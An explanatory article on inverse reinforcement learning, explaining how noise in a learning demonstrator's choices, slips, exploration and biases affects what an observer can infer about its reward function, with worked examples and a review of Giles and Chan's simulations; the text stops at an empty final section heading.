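# How noise in a learning agent's behaviour affects what an observer can infer about its goals

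## Inferring goals from an agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which is a numerical measure of success, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, an observer watches a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and tries to recover the reward function behind its behaviour.

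Some goals, such as courtesy in a self-driving car, are hard to write down directly (Giles and Chan, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, 2020). A reward function is also more portable than copied actions, because an observer who knows the reward can work out new behaviour when the environment changes (Ramachandran and Amir, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2007).

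Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator has already mastered the task. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Real demonstrators make mistakes, and many are still learning how to do the task, or even what they like. It is less settled how much an observer can learn from such demonstrators.

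### A small decision problem

Work on IRL usually describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

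Suppose a listener opens a music app and starts at the menu, which is the first state. The listener can play the jazz station, which gives 1 unit of enjoyment and ends the session, or open the folk archive, which gives none but leads to a second state. In the archive, the listener can play a record, which gives 2 units, or give up, which gives 0. Either choice ends the session. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

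A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. For a listener who always plays a record on reaching the archive, opening the archive has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for jazz. For a listener who gives up half the time, the value drops to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and jazz becomes the better choice. The two listeners have the same tastes but follow different policies. This is one reason an observer who ignores the learning can misjudge a learner's tastes from its choices.

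A trajectory lists the states the agent visited and the action it took in each during one run through the process. Here, the agent might have opened the archive from the menu, then played a record in the archive.

### Working backwards from choices

Now suppose the observer knows how the app works but not what the listener enjoys. The observer writes the reward function with an unknown parameter, θ, which has two possible values. One represents a folk lover, who gets 2 units of reward from a folk record and 1 from jazz, and the other represents a jazz lover, for whom these rewards are reversed. Before observing the listener, the observer gives each value a probability of one half.

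Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir set out in their paper, treats each observed action as evidence about θ. After a trajectory τ, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ) × P(θ)

The updated probability of each candidate reward function is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance that a demonstrator with that reward function would have acted as observed. Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely identifies a single one. They illustrate this with a four-state process in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy.

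Perfect behaviour makes an agent's goals more ambiguous. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. If the agent takes the best option every time, the observer learns that the others are worse, but not by how much.

To apply Bayes' rule the observer needs P(τ | θ), and so needs a model of how tastes produce choices. The usual one is Boltzmann choice:

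P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b available in state s

The demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with higher values, and β controls how strong this preference is. The demonstrator chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1 as β increases.

In the music example, take Q to be the action value under the best possible policy. The folk lover then values opening the archive at 1.8 and jazz at 1, while the jazz lover values them at 0.9 and 2. With β = 1, the folk lover opens the archive 69% of the time and the jazz lover 25% of the time. An observer who sees the listener open the archive once should therefore raise the probability of "folk lover" from 50% to 73%. With β = 3 the same observation raises it to 96%, and with β = 0 it stays at 50%. This matches the ordinary intuition that an observer learns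 less from a choice when it is more random.

(Definitions vary a little. Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal action values, as above. Giles and Chan use the action values of the noisy policy itself, so that the calculation includes the demonstrator's own future mistakes.)

### Why the Boltzmann model became standard

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning. It is the default partly because it is convenient. Ramachandran and Amir wanted better actions to be more probable, and they adopted the exponential form because it fits that assumption and "is easy to reason with". The formula also tolerates error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that if the observer assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator, every choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward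 function, so a single slip could lead the observer to rule out the true one. Under a finite β, a slip counts only as weak evidence in the wrong direction. This tolerance matters with real data, such as the driving records for which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the closely related method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe such records as inherently noisy and imperfect.

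There are also principled arguments for the formula. The oldest goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative probability of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) show in *LESS is More* that this leads to the Boltzmann model if we assume that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward.

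Pitis derives the exponential instead of assuming it. Pitis assumes only that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends on the difference between their values, and that better actions are always more probable. With three actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, while the value differences add. So the function that turns value differences into probability ratios must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, with β as the one free constant.

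Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They imagine a person who settles for an average reward that is a fixed amount below the best available. Many patterns of choice fit that description. If the observer picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further assumptions, the result is Boltzmann choice, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the formula by treating deliberation as something that uses resources.

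The formula is still an inaccurate description of people. Its best-known fault is that it counts near-duplicates as separate options. Pitis considers a choice among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, although a sensible chooser might treat them as one option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that human motivation does not reduce entirely to utility functions.

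Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, as Pitis notes. If every reward doubles and β halves, the choice probabilities stay the same. An observer who sees inconsistent choices therefore cannot tell a careless person with strong preferences (low β, large rewards) from a careful person with weak ones (high β, small rewards), unless something else fixes β or the scale.

### Stationary and learning demonstrators

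Ramachandran and Amir assume that their demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward rather than explore, and that its policy is stationary, meaning that it stays the same throughout the observations. The second assumption greatly simplifies the calculation because, once the observer fixes θ, each choice is independent of the earlier ones. The observer can then multiply the probabilities of the separate actions and ignore their order. A stationary policy need not be optimal, and one of their test demonstrators was a program whose learning they halted a little short of the optimal policy.

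A learning demonstrator is one whose policy changes with experience. Giles and Chan mention a person using a music recommender, who may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they have tried it. If that person uses the app above and has never heard folk, they have no reason to open the archive or to avoid it. An observer can learn nothing about their tastes from their first choice, but may learn a good deal from their choices a few sessions later. An observer who assumes a stationary policy will read the early sampling as settled indifference between folk and jazz, because under the Boltzmann formula equal probabilities imply equal values.

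In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in which a film viewer tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the favourite. They also point out that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration". It describes an agent that does not always choose the best option, and such an agent could go on making the same proportion of mistakes forever. A model of a learner also needs an account of how the agent's estimates improve.

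A demonstrator may also be learning things other than their own tastes. Giles and Chan mention people who get quicker at showing a robot how to do a task as they come to understand the equipment, and people who label images before they fully understand the instructions. These people may know their goal from the start but still have to learn how to achieve it.

Giles and Chan build a learner from two parts. One part turns the learner's current estimates of the action values into a policy, using the Boltzmann formula. The other revises those estimates after each trajectory, in the light of the rewards received. Their observer knows both parts but not θ, and proceeds as follows:

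1. For every candidate θ, the observer keeps a simulated learner, and all of these start from the same initial estimates.
2. When a new trajectory comes in, the observer calculates how probable it was under each simulated learner's current policy, and updates the probability of each θ accordingly.
3. The observer then works out what rewards that trajectory would have produced under each θ, and lets each simulated learner update on its own version of the rewards.
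4. The observer repeats this with the next trajectory.

The inference depends mostly on the third step. The observer never sees the listener's enjoyment, but can calculate how a folk lover and a jazz lover would each have felt on hearing that record, then check whose predicted next choice is closer to the listener's actual one. The order of the trajectories matters here because each one changes what the observer should expect next.

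Russell (1998) introduced IRL to the AI community in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Guo and colleagues quote him asking there whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work nevertheless studied demonstrators with fixed policies. Guo and colleagues returned to the question for bandits, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, have since formalized it for decision processes with many states.

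### Measuring what the observer learns

To say that one demonstrator is "more informative" than another, one needs a measure, and the common measures do not always agree.

The main one in Giles and Chan's work is mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about θ. Entropy measures the uncertainty, in bits. Two equally likely candidates make 1 bit of uncertainty, sixteen make 4 bits, and certainty is 0. In symbols, with H for entropy:

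- Information from one trajectory taken alone: m = H(θ) − H(θ | that trajectory)
- Cumulative information from all trajectories so far: M = H(θ) − H(θ | all of them)

M is not simply the sum of the m's, because it can't exceed the observer's initial uncertainty about the goal. If there is 1 bit to learn and each of ten trajectories would yield half a bit on its own, the m's add up to 5 bits, but M is at most 1 bit, so at least 4 of the 5 bits are repeated information.

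A comparison of two listeners shows how large the effect can be. The observer again has two hypotheses, folk lover and jazz lover, at even odds. The first listener makes one choice, which matches their true taste with probability 80%, and then leaves the app on repeat, so that every later session is a copy of the first. The second listener chooses afresh every time but is less reliable, and matches their true taste only 70% of the time. Taken alone, any session of the first listener is worth 0.28 bits, and any session of the second is worth 0.12. Cumulatively, the order soon reverses:

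| Sessions observed | First listener: one choice, copied (bits) | Second listener: fresh choices (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Every one of the first listener's sessions would be useful to an observer who had seen no others. After the first, they add nothing.

A stationary demonstrator draws each action afresh from its policy, unlike the listener with the app on repeat. If there are only two hypotheses and the policy differs between them, enough observations will eventually show which is true. Repetition becomes a problem when there are more hypotheses than the policy can separate. Suppose the observer also wants to know whether the listener prefers blues to opera. A listener who nearly always plays folk will quickly reveal a love of folk, but hundreds more sessions will add little evidence about blues and opera. Giles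 and Chan similarly describe their stationary demonstrators as giving "highly informative answers to a single question". They regard the cumulative measure as the more important one, which seems right for any observer who can keep a record of past observations.

Mutual information is a valid score only if the observer's model of the demonstrator is correct. When the model may be wrong, Giles and Chan report the posterior probability the observer assigns to the true θ. This score, too, can cover one trajectory or all of them together.

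An average of posterior probabilities can hide overconfidence. An observer who always gives the truth 50% has the same average as one who gives it 99% half the time and 1% the other half. Log loss, defined as −log₂ of the probability given to the truth, distinguishes them. The first observer averages 1 bit and the second about 3.3, where lower is better. If the observer's model is correct, the average log loss equals the remaining uncertainty, so the mutual information M is the starting uncertainty minus the average log loss. If the model is wrong, the average log loss can be higher than it was before the observer saw anything.

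The last family of measures compares the estimated rewards with the true ones. Ramachandran and Amir use the distance between the two, and separately the value an agent would lose by acting on the estimate. Guo and colleagues use the average absolute error in each option's estimated payoff. These measures can give very different results. An observer who thinks that a folk record gives our listener 5 units, when it gives 2, has made a large error about the reward but none about what the listener should do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore arrange their measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the observer find the best action, while the strongest requires the full set of values, so a demonstrator may be very informative by the weakest measure and nearly useless by the strongest.

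In some of Giles and Chan's simulations, an observer learned more from one kind of learner as the noise increased. This is surprising because one would expect noise to obscure the evidence and leave the observer knowing less by any of these measures.

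## The different things called noise

Noise can enter at several points between what an agent wants and what an observer records, and its effect on the inference depends on where it enters. Giles and Chan give a small example that distinguishes these points. An agent has two actions, which we can picture as two buttons. Button A normally delivers an apple and button B a banana. The observer wants to know which fruit the agent prefers, so θ has two possible values, "apple lover" and "banana lover".

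Suppose the agent is an apple lover, but the observer's notes say that it got a banana. This could have happened in at least seven ways:

| What happened | Does the agent plan around it? | Does it change what the agent learns? | Can the observer see it? | Does it carry information about θ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice:** the agent pressed B by chance | In some models | Yes, by changing which fruit it tastes | Sees the press, but not that it was chance | Yes, through how often each error occurs |
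| **Slip:** the agent pressed A and a banana came out | Yes, if it knows the risk | Yes | Yes, if both button and fruit are visible | Not by itself, but the agent's reaction can |
| **Variable reward:** the last apple was sour, so the agent pressed B | Goes by the average | Yes | No | Mostly hides it |
| **Noisy learning:** the agent misjudged its past apples | Usually not | Yes | No | Mostly hides it |
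| **Exploration:** the agent pressed B to find out about bananas | It is the plan | Yes | Sees the press, but not the motive | Yes, especially in what the agent does next |
| **Systematic bias:** B was closer and the agent is short-sighted | Usually not | Yes | Only as a pattern over many choices | Yes, if the observer models the bias |
| **Misreading:** the agent got an apple and the observer wrote "banana" | No | No | Rarely | No |

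### Random choice

Two common models of random choice are Boltzmann choice and ε-greedy choice. Under Boltzmann choice, the more value the agent would lose by an error, the less often it makes that error. Under ε-greedy choice, the agent picks at random on a fixed fraction of occasions and otherwise takes the action it rates highest.

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to the agent and a banana 0. A Boltzmann agent with β = 2 presses B 12% of the time. If the banana is worth 0.8 instead, this rises to 40%. An ε-greedy agent that picks at random 20% of the time presses B 10% of the time in both cases. The observer can therefore use the Boltzmann agent's errors to learn how strongly it prefers apples, but can learn only which fruit the ε-greedy agent prefers.

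Psychologists similarly distinguish "tremble" errors, which occur at a constant rate, from errors that become more common as the options get closer in value. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that people make errors of the second kind. When people chose twice between the same two gambles, and the gambles had similar expected values, they reversed their choice about 25% of the time. In two studies where one gamble was plainly better, people were inconsistent only about 2% and 5% of the time. An example of such a choice is a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, versus a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. A constant error rate cannot produce both the 25% reversal rate and these much lower rates.

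Whether the agent allows for its own future mistakes depends on which of the two definitions of action value the model uses.

### Slips

Now suppose the agent chooses correctly and presses A, but the machine delivers a banana. In Giles and Chan's example this happens with probability ε, the slip probability. (The ε in "ε-greedy" is a different quantity, a rate of random choice.)

The noise in Giles and Chan's surprising result is the slip probability, ε, which affects how the world carries out the agent's actions. In their larger simulations the agent moves around a grid, and a slip sends it at right angles to the direction it chose. Giles and Chan separately vary the randomness in how the agent chooses its actions, through β. The result therefore does not mean that a learner became more informative by deciding more erratically. This is easy to miss because the paper describes both a low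 β and a high ε as noise in the agent's actions.

The two are also easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on an agent that has finished learning. An apple lover who knows ε will value button A at 1 − ε and button B at ε, so the gap between them is 1 − 2ε. With β = 2, the agent presses A 88% of the time when there are no slips, 77% when ε = 0.2, and 50% when ε = 0.5, because the buttons are then worth the same. An agent with β = 1.2 and no slips would also press A 77% of the time, so an observer who saw only the button presses could not tell it apart from the agent with β = 2 and ε = 0.2.

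Slips affect a learner differently because they give it experiences it did not choose. An apple lover who presses A and gets a banana will revise its estimates after tasting the banana. Giles and Chan's observer sees both the action and the state it led to, so it can tell when a slip has occurred. An observer who saw only the fruit would learn less. With β = 2 and ε = 0.2, seeing a settled agent press A raises the probability of "apple lover" from 50% to 77%, while seeing only an apple come out raises it to 66%.

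A learner cannot always learn from its slips. Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage*, asked people to reach for a target without seeing their hand. The only feedback was whether they had hit it, and the direction that counted as a hit gradually shifted. In their model, each reach is the sum of the person's current aim, a deliberate variation that the person knows about, and motor noise that they don't. After a hit, the person adds the deliberate variation to their aim. They cannot add the motor noise, so a hit that came from it teaches them nothing about where to aim.

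The model fits suggested that twelve patients with cerebellar damage had more motor noise than healthy people of the same age but explored about as much. The patients succeeded on 57% of trials, compared with 73% for the healthy group, and their average reach never got as far as the final target zone. Giles and Chan's learner has an advantage over the patients because it always knows which state it has reached.

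### Variable rewards and noisy learning

The agent may also get exactly the fruit it chose and find that this apple is sour. If it already knows how good apples are on average, one sour apple doesn't change its plans, because an action value is an average. But an agent that is still learning the average can be misled. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had people choose between two slot machines whose payouts varied with a standard deviation of 8 points and whose average payouts differed by as little as 4 points. At a 4-point gap, a person who tried each machine once would see the worse one pay more about 36% of the time.

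Variable rewards are a problem for the observer too, because Giles and Chan's method of filling in the unseen rewards works only if each θ fixes exactly what every outcome is worth. If some apples are better than others, the observer can't tell whether the agent just had a good or a bad one, and the simulated learners diverge from the real learner.

Noise inside the learning process has a similar effect. Sanborn and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between options whose values changed over time. The best-fitting model added noise to each update of a person's estimates of those values. Such errors stay in the estimates and affect later choices, whereas a random press of the wrong button affects only one choice. More noise in choice also does not always come with more noise in learning. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports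 that in one of three conditions, people chose more variably than in the other two but learned more precisely.

### Exploration

An agent that loves apples but has never tried a banana may press B just to find out what bananas are like. This isn't a mistake, even if the banana turns out to be worse than an apple.

Wang and Wilson's experiment shows how exploration differs from a fixed rate of error. They dictated the first four plays of each game to control what people knew about the two machines, then allowed either one or six free choices. On the first free choice, people were more likely to pick the machine that had paid less so far when they had six choices than when they had one. If they had seen one machine less often than the other, having six choices also made them more likely to pick that machine. Trying an uncertain option is worth more when people can use what they learn in later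 choices.

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, a preference for the less familiar option, from random exploration, a general increase in variability. The two seem to have different causes in the brain. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit that region and found that directed exploration fell but random exploration did not.

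Some apparent carelessness may also be exploration. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to report whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The rats made some errors even on easy trials. Such lapses are usually put down to inattention or clumsiness. But the estimated lapse rate was 21% for clicks alone, 17% for flashes alone and 6% for both together, and clumsiness should not depend on the stimulus. When the researchers changed the reward for one response, only the lapses involving that response changed. They conclude that lapses are informative about how the animal values its actions. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019) supports this with data from monkeys, which learned most from rewards in the sessions when they lapsed most.

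An observer can therefore learn about θ from exploration, but needs to know what the agent had left to learn. The observer can infer little about the agent's tastes from its first banana, as with the music listener's first folk record, but can infer more if the agent goes back for another. If the agent presses B on its last turn, curiosity is a poor explanation, because the agent can't use what it finds out.

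### Systematic bias

Suppose the banana is within reach and the apple is a short walk away. A short-sighted apple lover may take the banana every time. The choice isn't random, but an observer whose model leaves out short-sightedness will have to explain it as error or as a taste for bananas.

Such biases can also look random when the circumstances that trigger them come and go. According to *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024), for example, errors like those of the rats can arise when earlier trials influence the current decision.

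Wang and Wilson tried to measure how much apparent noise has a hidden cause of this kind. They presented each game twice without telling the participants. If someone picks the worse machine 30% of the time purely at random, their two choices should differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the repeated games. If they always follow a hidden rule based on the payouts they have seen, their choices should never differ. Participants fell between these extremes, and Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability (uncertainty range 5% to 29%) came from a consistent response to what people had seen. The remaining 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes any cause that differed between the two occasions, such as where the person was looking.

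Some of the noise in an observer's model of an agent is behaviour the model leaves out, such as the effects of a bias. An observer who knows about the bias can correct for it or even use it as evidence about the agent's goals.

### Misreading by the observer

Noise may come from the observer's sensors even when the agent does nothing unusual. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) describes a robot that watches a person sort onions and throw out the blemished ones. If the robot's camera misses a blemish, the robot records the person throwing away a good onion.

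Misreading has no effect on the agent's plans or on what it learns, so it can only make θ harder to infer. Suppose an observer's camera mistakes one button for the other 10% of the time. With β = 2 and no slips, a recorded press of A should raise the probability of "apple lover" to 80%, not the 88% a perfect camera would justify. An observer who ignores the camera's errors will still say 88% and be overconfident.

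The usual remedy is an observation model, which gives the probability of each recorded state and action given the true one. The observer then weights each possible true sequence of states and actions by how well it explains the recording. Shahryari and Doshi (2017) used this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* for a robot inferring another robot's patrol route from a limited view and the sound of its movements. They assumed that the observer already knew how unreliable its sensors were, whereas Arora and colleagues' method estimates that unreliability from the data. In a small test, 8 of the 9 onions that Arora and colleagues' robot threw out were blemished, compared with 7 of 10 and 5 of 9 for two methods without an observation model.

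A blocked view is easier to handle than a misreading, because the observer usually knows which part of the trajectory is missing. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) deals with both problems together.

### Deliberate teaching

An agent may also accept a worse outcome to inform the observer. This can look like noise, but the agent has no reason to do it when nobody is watching, whereas an agent that chooses at random will do so whether or not it is observed.

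*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip's value is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

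People teach this way without being told to. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had participants cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Participants who knew someone else would learn from watching them revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just doing the task. Their detours looked inefficient, but a model of an ordinary planner explained them poorly, even when it was allowed to behave more randomly. A model of a teacher choosing paths to reveal which tiles were safe explained them better.

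## Simulations in which noise made a learner more informative

The idea that noise could help an observer comes from a short paper by Giles and Chan, presented at a 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They used simulated demonstrators because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so nobody can check an observer's answer against it. Their main finding was that a learner could reveal more than a demonstrator with a fixed policy. The finding about noise is in the appendix.

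### How the simulated learners learn

Each learner keeps a table with one number for every combination of state and action. The number is its current estimate of the action's value in that state, and every estimate starts at zero. The learner chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to these estimates, so during its first trajectory it chooses completely at random. After each trajectory it goes back over the actions it took and moves each estimate towards a target, y:

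new estimate = N/(N + 1) × old estimate + 1/(N + 1) × y

N is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state. If N counts only earlier occasions, the first visit replaces the initial zero with the target, the second moves the estimate halfway to the new target, and the hundredth moves it one hundredth of the way. The estimate is then the plain average of all the targets so far.

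Giles and Chan use three rules for calculating the target:

- **Direct evaluation** adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed the action, until the end of the trajectory: y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- **Q-learning** counts only the immediate reward and relies on the learner's own estimates for the rest: y = r₀ + γV, where V is the average of the estimates in the next state, weighted by how often the learner would choose each action there.
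- **TD(λ)** mixes the two: y = r₀ + γ(λy′ + (1 − λ)V), where y′ is the target for the next action in the trajectory. Setting λ = 0 gives Q-learning and λ = 1 gives direct evaluation.

(Textbook Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state instead of the average. The average makes sense for a learner that will go on choosing noisily, because it reflects what the learner's own noisy policy would earn.)

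The earlier music app example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that in their first session, a folk lover with β = 1 opens the archive, which gives no reward, and then plays a record, which gives 2 units. Suppose also that the learner calculates all its targets from the estimates it held when the session began.

| Rule | Target for opening the archive | Chance of opening it next time |
|---|---|---|
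| Q-learning (λ = 0) | 0 | 50% |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Direct evaluation (λ = 1) | 1.8 | 86% |

The Q-learner now assigns value to the records, but not yet to the step that led to them. If the second session goes the same way, its estimate for opening the archive will rise to 0.79, and it will open the archive 69% of the time in the third session. In Q-learning, a reward's effect spreads back roughly one step per trajectory, so a learner that finds a reward six moves from its start needs several trajectories before its first move improves.

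Direct evaluation carries a result back to earlier actions at once, but it also counts everything that went wrong later in the trajectory. If the listener had opened the archive and then given up by accident, direct evaluation would have recorded opening the archive as worthless. A Q-learner that had already learned about the records would have left the accident out when it updated that estimate.

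Giles and Chan compare these learners with a stationary demonstrator, which also follows the Boltzmann formula but starts with the correct action values for its own noisy policy. They expect a learner to eventually reach the same policy in simple environments, although they note that it may explore too little to get there.

### The observer's calculation

The observer runs one simulated copy of the learner for each candidate θ and checks which copy best predicts the learner's choices.

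Suppose a listener learns by direct evaluation with β = 1, and the observer thinks the listener is equally likely to be a folk lover or a jazz lover.

1. In the first session, the listener opens the archive and plays a record. Both copies choose at random at this point, so each had a 25% chance of doing the same. The odds stay even.
2. The observer fills in the rewards it can't see. The record would have given a folk lover 2 units and a jazz lover 1. The folk lover's copy now values opening the archive at 1.8, and the jazz lover's copy values it at 0.9. Both still value jazz at 0, because neither has tried it.
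3. In the second session, the listener plays jazz. The folk lover's copy had a 14% chance of doing this and the jazz lover's copy had a 29% chance, so the probability of "folk lover" falls from 50% to 33%.
4. The observer fills in the rewards again. Jazz would have given a folk lover 1 unit and a jazz lover 2.
5. In the third session, the listener plays jazz again. The chances were 31% and 75%, and the probability of "folk lover" falls to 17%.

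The observer can infer nothing from a learner's first trajectory because every candidate learner starts with the same estimates, a point Giles and Chan make for a simpler example. A stationary demonstrator, by contrast, gives evidence from its first move.

Because there are only a few candidates, the observer can do this calculation exactly. The resulting mutual information is the upper limit on what any observer could learn, because it is the largest reduction in the observer's initial log loss that any method of inference can achieve (*Human irrationality*, 2021). An observer with a cruder method, or a worse model of the learner, would learn less.

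### The gridworld

Giles and Chan based their first large experiment on Frozen Lake, a small game in which a player crosses a grid without falling through the ice. Their grid has 5 × 5 cells, including one hole and two cells with rewards. The demonstrator starts in a random cell and chooses a direction at each step, for at most 100 steps. Each reward is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions, so the observer starts with about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. The discount factor is 0.98, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 82% of its value.

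The experiment covers eight values of ε, the probability of a sideways slip, between 0.2 and 0.66. If slips to the left and right are equally likely, then at the top of this range the demonstrator is about equally likely to go in the direction it intended, to the left of it, or to the right of it. Its choice still affects where it goes, because a slip never sends it backwards. In the example with the apple and banana buttons, by contrast, ε = 0.5 made the choice irrelevant.

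Each of the 150 simulations used a reward function drawn at random. The plots in the main text average over slip probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so they show the effect of β but not the effect of slips. The Q-learner could be more informative than the stationary demonstrator at β = 2, but the stationary demonstrator was more informative at β = 10. If one of two actions is worth half a unit more than the other, an agent chooses it 73% of the time at β = 2 and more than 99% of the time at β = 10.

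Lowering β, which makes choices more random, weakened the evidence from every demonstrator on the grid, but it affected the stationary demonstrator more than the learners. This is why the Q-learner was more informative than the stationary demonstrator at β = 2.

Giles and Chan do not explain why the learner fell behind at β = 10. One likely reason is that it stopped exploring too soon. Suppose a learner has found a reward and raised its estimate for one direction to 1, while its estimates for the other directions are still 0. With β = 2, it will take the familiar direction about 7 times for each time it tries a particular alternative. With β = 10, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Such a learner may keep returning to the first reward it finds, so that the observer never sees how much it values the second.

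The appendix gives the results for each slip probability separately. As slips became more common:

- The **stationary demonstrator** became less informative, as in the button example.
- The **direct-evaluation learner** hardly changed. In the button example, the information from this kind of learner does not depend on ε at all.
- The **Q-learner** appeared to become more informative.

Giles and Chan say only that noise "appeared" to make the Q-learner more informative. They show the pattern in plots, but they do not report the size of the improvement or test whether it could be due to chance. With 150 simulations and 25 reward functions, each reward function came up about six times on average, so a small difference between two slip probabilities could easily be due to chance. The Q-learner was already generally more informative than the direct-evaluation learner.

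### Random decision processes

Results from a single grid may depend on its peculiarities, so Giles and Chan also generated decision processes at random, with two actions and three to six states. Two of the states give a reward of either −1 or 1. There are 16 candidate reward functions, the number that results if each of the two actions in each of those two states has its own reward, so the observer has 4 bits to learn. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, and the demonstrators have little reason to plan far ahead. Giles and Chan ran 200 simulations of 200 trajectories each.

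In all of these experiments, the Q-learner gave less information per trajectory than the stationary demonstrator but more in total, usually overtaking it within the first 30 trajectories. An observer who saw only one trajectory would therefore do better with a demonstrator that had already mastered the task, but one who could watch for a while would do better with the learner.

Giles and Chan explain this by comparing a stationary demonstrator to someone who keeps answering a single question. A learner answers many questions, because its changes in behaviour show how much it liked each trajectory it has experienced so far. Each answer is less informative, but the answers overlap less because they address different questions.

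Random choice had a different effect here than on the grid. A higher β, which makes choices less random, generally increased the information in each trajectory but reduced the total. Giles and Chan attribute this to the narrow scope of near-optimal behaviour, from which the observer learns the best course of action but very little about the rewards elsewhere. So noise in the demonstrator's choices can also increase what an observer learns, at least in these small processes and over many trajectories.

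The evidence that slips made the Q-learner more informative comes only from the grid. The experiments on random processes cannot confirm it, because the transitions in those processes are uncertain but there is no slip probability to vary on its own.

The total information also tended to rise with the number of states. Giles and Chan do not find this surprising, since a process with more states has more starting points and possible trajectories, which give a demonstrator more ways to reveal its goals.

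### The early spike in information

On the grid, trajectories near the start of the direct-evaluation learner's training were more informative than later ones. In the random processes, early trajectories were more informative for both kinds of learner, though the difference was smaller for the Q-learner. The difference also seemed to be larger when there were more states.

Giles and Chan suggest that the observer can connect a choice to a particular past experience more easily when the learner has had few of them. If a listener has played two records and now avoids folk, one of those two records is probably the reason. After two hundred records, any one of them has little effect on what the listener does next.

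The learning rate contributes to this spike. Because the learner averages its targets, each new target moves an estimate a smaller fraction of the way toward it than the one before. Many people do not learn this way. Someone whose tastes drift, or who gives more weight to recent experience, would keep reacting strongly to new outcomes, and an observer might see no such spike.

The spike also depends on the observer knowing what the learner has already experienced, because the observer needs that history to predict the learner's next choice. An observer who saw a single early trajectory, with no record of the ones before it, could not link the learner's choices to those experiences. For a learner, the "information from one trajectory" makes most sense as the information that trajectory would give an observer who knew the learner's history but had not yet drawn any conclusions from it.

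### The suggested explanation and its limits

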